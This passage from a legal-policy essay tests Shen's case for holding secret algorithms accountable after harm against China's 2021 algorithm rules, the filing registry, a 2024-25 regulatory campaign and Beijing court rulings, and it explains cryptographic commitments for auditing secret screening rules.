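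Shavell's factors help to test Shen's conclusions about his own examples. Shen's preference for accountability over disclosure is strongest for a missile test that goes astray and destroys civilian property. Everyone can see the damage, there is little doubt who fired the missile, and the state can pay, so the victims could receive compensation without anyone examining the software.

The audit Shen recommends for a faulty breathalyser would work if the police had kept the device and its maintenance records, but they might have replaced a worn probe before the audit. Airport screening is harder to challenge, because a passenger whom officers take aside cannot tell whether a biased rule, chance or an officer's dislike led to it. Few passengers would have the evidence to bring a claim.

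### Sealing a rule in advance

Joshua Kroll and his colleagues suggested techniques that could provide this evidence without publishing the rule. Shen lists four in a footnote: software verification, cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and fair random selection. He does not explain them, although they would considerably strengthen his case on airports.

Suppose an airport wants to search one passenger in twenty at random. Before the day begins, it writes down its rule $R$ and chooses a long random number $s$, called a seed. It keeps both secret but publishes a commitment,

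$$c = H(R, s),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from $c$ to the rule or the seed, and the airport cannot feasibly find a different rule and seed that produce the same $c$. The published string therefore works like a sealed envelope.

During the day, a computer combines the seed with each passenger's number $n$ to produce a value $F(s,n)$ between 0 and 1. It selects the passenger if this value is below 0.05. The values look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed, so a terrorist cannot predict them.

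If a passenger later complains, the airport shows $R$ and $s$ to an inspector in confidence. The inspector recalculates $c$ to confirm that these are the rule and seed the airport sealed, then recalculates the value for each passenger and compares the results with the record of searches. If an officer picked someone on a whim, the results usually won't match the record. The same method works for a rule that selects passengers by particular traits, which an airport has more reason to hide. The airport could even use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the sealed rule led to a particular search without revealing the rule to the inspector.

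The airport has to make the commitment before the searches. Otherwise, it could write a rule that selected exactly the people its officers had already searched, and the inspector would find nothing wrong. It might also try many seeds before committing, until one selected a passenger it wanted to search. To prevent this, the computer can combine the seed with a number the airport doesn't control, such as the result of a public lottery drawn after the airport has published $c$.

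A commitment proves only that the airport followed its rule. Someone still has to examine the rule, or test it on sample passengers, to find out whether it discriminates. But the commitment addresses Shen's doubt about whether officials apply the rule they claim to apply, and it keeps the secrecy he wants.

Shen expects ex post regulation to encourage such techniques. It would probably encourage honest operators to use them, since they could use a commitment to defend themselves in court, but an operator with something to hide would prefer to leave no proof. Lawmakers could require commitments, or let courts presume misconduct where an operator hasn't made one, but operators would have to know about either rule before they acted. Accountability for secret algorithms therefore depends on some duties that apply in advance, even if those duties don't include public disclosure.

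### Transparency for its own sake

An Jincheng's objection would hold even if liability worked perfectly. An defends people's freedom to adapt to an algorithm, but also argues that transparency protects their dignity, because people want to know the reasons for a decision as well as its result. An mentions the heroine of the film *The Story of Qiu Ju*, who refuses to give up until she gets an explanation, and a lawyer who sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a price-cutting promotion. In An's view, companies that keep such algorithms secret treat customers merely as a means of winning more customers.

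An also wants transparency so that trust in algorithms rests on understanding. Patients will hesitate to accept a diagnosis from a program if they don't know how accurate it is, and people who trust algorithms blindly are easy to manipulate.

The third part of An's argument concerns power. An compares transparency to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. An thinks companies likewise restrain themselves when the public can see what they do. The main example is Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. According to An, the media reported that its algorithm for predicting delivery times put pressure on riders and endangered road safety. An believes the conditions for legal liability would have been hard to meet. Meituan still disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its public image.

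If An is right about the legal obstacles, this is a real difficulty for Shen, because it was hard to hold Meituan accountable for the harm its algorithm did. But Shen can fairly reply that, by An's account, Meituan disclosed its algorithm voluntarily, after journalists had reported the effects on riders. The pressure came from attention to consequences, as Shen recommends, and not from a duty to disclose. Concern for reputation is also an unreliable restraint. It works on a famous consumer brand, but a firm that sells credit scores to banks may have no public image to protect.

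Shen can also accept much of the argument from dignity, because Qiu Ju wanted her explanation after the event and Shen classes explanation as ex post regulation. Shen and An nearly agree about source code. An admits that publishing it does little for freedom or dignity, since hardly anyone can read it, so An would only encourage companies to publish it or say why they don't.

Shen and An still differ over people whom an algorithm treats correctly. If a bank's program accurately predicts that a borrower will default, and the bank lawfully refuses the loan, the bank has done nothing wrong to be held accountable for. An thinks the bank still owes the borrower an explanation. Shen could agree, but he would need a reason other than preventing or compensating harm, and he doesn't give one in his article.

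## How do China's later rules compare with his position?

Shen published his article in 2019, before China adopted its main rules on algorithms in 2021, and there is no evidence that he influenced them. An cites him as an opponent of transparency but does not say that the drafters used his ideas.

The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, without having to show that the decision was wrong. The rules therefore cover a borrower whom a program correctly judges to be a bad risk.

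### Three documents from 2021

That right is in Article 24 of the law, which applies when someone uses a program to assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and to make decisions on that basis. The decisions must be transparent and the results fair, and prices must not differ unreasonably between customers. People can turn down personalised marketing and reject a major decision that a program has made alone.

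The law also imposes duties before and after the decision. A company must assess the effects on individuals before it uses personal data for automated decisions, and must keep the assessment report for at least three years. If it then infringes someone's rights in their personal information and causes harm, Article 69 makes it liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This is close to what Shen wanted, since the victim does not have to find out what went wrong inside the program. Article 70 also lets prosecutors and certain consumer organisations sue when an infringement affects many people, which partly addresses Shavell's worry about victims who never sue. But a company trying to prove that it was not at fault will probably rely on its earlier assessment, so the duty to assess beforehand makes liability under this law work better.

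In September 2021 nine party and government bodies issued the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (translated by DigiChina, a Stanford project, 2021). Under this document, companies should "take primary responsibility for the outcomes produced in applying algorithms", which sounds much like Shen's position. It also calls for a filing system and tells officials to urge companies to disclose their algorithms' basic principles, objectives and decision criteria. An reads it as requiring transparency, but "urge" is weaker than a requirement, and the document sets no penalties of its own.

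The 2021 Provisions are binding but narrower. They cover internet services that use algorithms to generate, recommend, rank or filter information, or to dispatch work, so a bank's credit model would probably fall outside them. The table sorts the main rules in all three documents.

| Rule | What it does | When it acts | Does it fit Shen's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding opinions, point 4 | Makes companies responsible for outcomes | Mostly after harm | Yes |
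| Guiding opinions, point 13 | Urges disclosure of principles and explanation of results | Before and after | Partly |
| Law, Article 24 | Requires transparent decisions | Before harm | No, though it doesn't mention code |
| Law, Article 24 | Gives a right to an explanation | After a decision | Yes |
| Provisions, Article 12 | Encourages transparent ranking and recommendation rules | Before harm | Largely, because it is voluntary |
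| Provisions, Article 16 | Requires notice that an algorithm is in use, and publication of its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | Before harm | No |
| Provisions, Article 17 | Lets users switch off recommendations or delete their tags | Before harm | He doesn't discuss it |
| Provisions, Article 17 | Requires an explanation, and liability, where an algorithm has a major effect on users | After the effect | Yes |
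| Provisions, Article 24 | Requires some providers to file information | Within ten working days of launch | No |
| Provisions, Article 31 | Penalises breaches | After a breach, with or without harm | Partly |

None of these rules makes a company publish its source code, so Shen's strongest objections to disclosure barely apply to them. The rules fit less well with his preference for waiting until an algorithm has done something. A Chinese commentary from early 2022, which the American think tank CSIS translated, praised the Provisions for covering the design of algorithms as well as their results, and described them as regulating algorithms before and during use.

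*Opening the 'black box' of algorithms* (2024) divides Chinese policy into three phases. Regulators first responded to events with penalties, then turned to ethics guidelines and self-discipline pacts, and finally to legislation. On this account, China had tried something like regulation after the fact and decided it needed more.

### How Article 12 became voluntary

An observes that the draft of the Provisions required transparency, whereas the final text only encourages it. This is correct for Article 12. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives the August 2021 draft in Chinese and English. Under that draft, providers "shall" make their rules for search, ranking, recommendation and display more transparent and understandable, and a provider that refused to correct a breach risked a fine of 5,000 to 30,000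 yuan. The final version says that the state encourages providers to make these rules more transparent and understandable, and its list of punishable breaches no longer includes Article 12.

The change partly fits Shen's view that transparency should be subsidiary. It also concerns ranking rules, which the PageRank case gave him most reason to want kept secret. An infers that the drafters had doubts about making transparency compulsory, but they may have had other reasons, such as the difficulty of deciding how transparent a rule must be to avoid a fine.

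Other changes strengthened enforcement. Article 16 of the final text kept the draft's requirement that providers tell users about their algorithms and publish the basic principles, with penalties for breaches. The draft also gave users who believed an algorithm had seriously affected them a right to demand an explanation and a remedy, but left breaches to other laws. The final Article 17 instead requires the provider to explain and bear liability "according to law", and Article 31 adds penalties. Shen could welcome both the drafters' decision to give up compulsory transparency for ranking rules and the changes that made it easier to punish a provider for failing to explain itself.

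DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) notes that the final rules also removed the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags. The commentary that CSIS translated defends the deletion on the grounds that "discriminatory" was too vague to apply. Article 21 still forbids unreasonable differences in how a provider treats consumers, including on price. The final rules therefore kept a ban on one harmful result but dropped a restriction on design.

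A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, faces a suspension of updates and a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless another law provides otherwise. The suspension could cost a large platform far more than the fine. An thinks the consequences of failing to notify users are too mild, and proposes treating that failure as a defective product warning. The company would then be liable without fault, and would owe punitive damages if it knew of the danger. An would also let people overturn an official decision if the agency hadn't told them that an algorithm made it. Both proposals use liability to enforce disclosure, a combination that Shen largely overlooks in his article.

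### What companies file

The filing duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, where the algorithm is used, a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish. If the filing is complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. The Provisions don't make approval depend on whether the algorithm is fair or safe, though they allow separate security assessments and inspections.

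The public sees very little of this. In August 2022 the Cyberspace Administration released the first 30 filings, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. As Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found, most consisted of a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo described how it ranks popular searches roughly as

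$$\text{popularity} = (\text{searches} + \text{discussion} + \text{sharing}) \times \text{interaction rate}.$$

Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed what the filing discloses. The filing leaves out how Weibo measures each quantity, which someone would need to know to manipulate the list or to show that Weibo had done so. It avoids the PageRank problem because it discloses almost nothing.

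Regulators get more information. Sheehan and Du, who work on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, studied the system's user manual and found that companies are asked for the name and source of every training dataset, and whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal data. Companies also upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du concluded that the government did not appear to receive the code itself, though some observers had assumed it would.

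An registered with the system and found that the form marked the fields on the model and its training data as optional, which the manual had not made clear. A company could leave them blank without affecting its filing. This is consistent with Sheehan and Du's account from the same week in December 2022, which reported that the system had a place for the datasets. The self-assessment was probably compulsory, because the manual put it under basic information, which An found to be required, and because the Provisions name it. The Cyberspace Administration may have changed the form since.

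Regulators can ask for more during an inspection. Article 28 requires providers to give "necessary" technical and data support, which could presumably include code, and Article 29 requires inspectors to protect trade secrets. Talbert recommends this kind of disclosure to regulators, while Shen considers it only briefly. It may not help regulators understand the algorithms. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. The meeting illustrates Shen's distinction between disclosing an algorithm and making it knowable.

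Still, the filing system weakens his claim that disclosure in advance is usually unworkable, because China made it workable by asking for much less than source code. Sheehan and Du think that even a rough overview of influential algorithms can help officials decide what to ask for next. A court that acts only after someone sues doesn't have that overview.

### The campaign of 2024 and 2025

On 12 November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies ordered a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms, to run until 14 February 2025. They announced it on 24 November. According to Guan, Sun and Bao's *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform* (2025), the previous round of action against platforms dealt with their expansion and with competition, while this one dealt with their rules and algorithms.

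Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* lists manipulated rankings, price discrimination and violations of workers' rights among the targets, and greater transparency among the aims. Cai Ming, of the Chinese law firm Guantao, adds "information cocoons", in which a service keeps showing people more of the same. Platforms had to inspect themselves against an official checklist that included whether users could choose their interests and whether measures against addiction worked. Most of these items concern what an algorithm does to people, as Shen would want, but platforms had to check them whether or not anyone had complained.

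The campaign also shows that the Provisions had settled little. After the press reports on its riders in 2020, Meituan replaced its exact delivery times with a flexible range. Article 20 of the Provisions then required platforms to protect riders' pay and rest, and the commentary that CSIS translated expressed hope that riders would no longer have to depend on viral articles. Yet Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the authorities were again telling platforms to correct algorithms that might exploit riders. Article 31 sets no penalty for breaching Article 20, so officials have to enforce it through other laws. Shen's complaint about disclosure, that nobody can be sure it works, also applies to a duty imposed in advance with little risk of punishment.

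In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued a standard on how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms, effective a month later. Association standards are voluntary, but judges could use this one to decide how much care a platform should have taken. It could also provide the kind of approved measures that Shen's later proposal for safe harbours would depend on.

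### What the courts have required

The Beijing Internet Court published eight "typical cases" on AI in September 2025. Chinese judges don't have to follow such cases, but China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* describes them as authoritative guidance.

In one case, a user called Tang posted a little over 200 characters of advice about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform's software classified the post as AI-generated text without the required label, so the platform hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI and sued for breach of contract.

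The court accepted that the platform could check posts in this way, and said that users should normally supply some evidence that they wrote their posts, such as a draft. But people don't keep drafts of an answer they type on the spot. Because the platform controlled the software and judged the result, it had to justify its decision. It submitted its algorithm filing, but the court could not connect the filing to the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unconvincing. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation, without deciding whether Tang had used AI.

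This case is the best Chinese example in support of Shen's position. The court held the platform accountable without examining the program, it asked for an explanation after the event, and the information filed in advance was useless. But Shen's claim that accountability does not depend on knowing the algorithm needs some adjustment, because the platform lost for lack of an explanation. To win a similar case, a platform will have to record why its software flags a post at the time it does so.

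The case did not test the right to an explanation in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law because Tang relied on the contract. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial Development and Review of the Rules on Explaining Algorithms") that this right is too vague for judges to apply consistently. They want courts to ask in turn whether a decision had a major effect, what the company must explain, how fully it must explain it, and what liability it faces if it fails to do so.

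Another of the Beijing cases concerned a bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion". Many users based theirs on a celebrity called He, uploaded his pictures and trained the character to flirt. Without telling He, the company used an algorithm to sort these characters and recommend them to other users. The court held that the company had organised and encouraged the infringement through its rules and the design of its algorithm, so it could not claim to be a neutral provider of technology. As in Grokster, the judges examined how the product worked without needing published code. The case supports liability for consequences and also shows that who is liable can depend on how the product was designed.

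The court has also had to decide which companies in a supply chain are liable. When a software firm cloned a voice actor's voice without permission, the court ordered that firm and the company that had given it the recordings to pay damages. Three businesses that had sold or used the finished product paid none because they were not at fault. In another case, the operator of a face-swapping app argued that another firm supplied the technology, but the court still held the operator liable because it had processed a video blogger's personal information without consent.

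Fault also decided a case in Hangzhou. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted the address was right and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it was not. The user sued the developer and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the developer was not at fault because it had used the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and had warned users that answers could be wrong. CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed.

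This ruling is awkward for Shen's position, because the developer avoided liability for a plainly false result through the care it had taken beforehand. That care included warning users, which is a modest form of transparency. Other claimants have done better. According to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), a court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction. However, an AI search service that had displayed links to pirated television escaped liability because it acted promptly and had no intent to infringe.

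### Preventing harm that courts cannot undo

Shen's approach looks weakest where compensation comes too late to help. Dong (2026), in *Mandating Proactive Algorithmic Accountability*, considers human trafficking on Chinese social media, where recommendation algorithms can connect traffickers with buyers and spread their advertisements. Dong objects that Chinese law is largely reactive, because platforms become liable only once someone has detected illegal content. This encourages platforms to delete posts but gives them little reason to change the system that promotes those posts. Dong would hold platforms liable for failing to design, monitor and improve their algorithms to prevent trafficking, arguing that they can do this more cheaply than anyone else.

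The description of current law is slightly overstated, since Article 8 of the Provisions already requires platforms to review their algorithms and results regularly. But a fine of at most 100,000 yuan is a weak incentive for a large platform, so Dong's case for heavier liability still holds.

Dong's proposal is only partly opposed to Shen's. It relies on liability, which Shen himself expects to make companies improve their designs, and it doesn't ask platforms to disclose anything. They differ over what should trigger liability. If a platform is liable only for trafficking cases traced to its algorithm, many cases will never count, because victims may be unable to report them. A duty to take precautions lets a regulator or court act on the missing precaution itself. But the regulator or court needs evidence of how the platform designed and tested its system, so Dong's scheme would need some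 access to information even though it requires no publication.

### Government systems

*Opening the 'black box' of algorithms* finds that the transparency Chinese regulators call for applies to platforms and industry, not to the algorithms the government uses in its own decisions. The Provisions support this finding because they govern internet information services.

The Personal Information Protection Law has a wider scope on paper because it applies to state bodies. Someone denied a benefit by a government algorithm could in principle invoke Article 24. But state bodies need not tell people how their data is used if doing so would impede official duties. If a state body breaks the law, Article 68 makes a higher authority responsible for ordering a correction and disciplining the officials responsible, whereas a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

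Shen would keep airport screening and missile software secret, and Chinese law doesn't conflict with that. But his reasons were specific to security, so they don't justify exempting a program that allocates school places or welfare payments from disclosure. The one system he would open, the voting machine, was also a public system. China has put its firmest disclosure duties on private platforms, which have trade secrets to lose and rankings that people want to manipulate.
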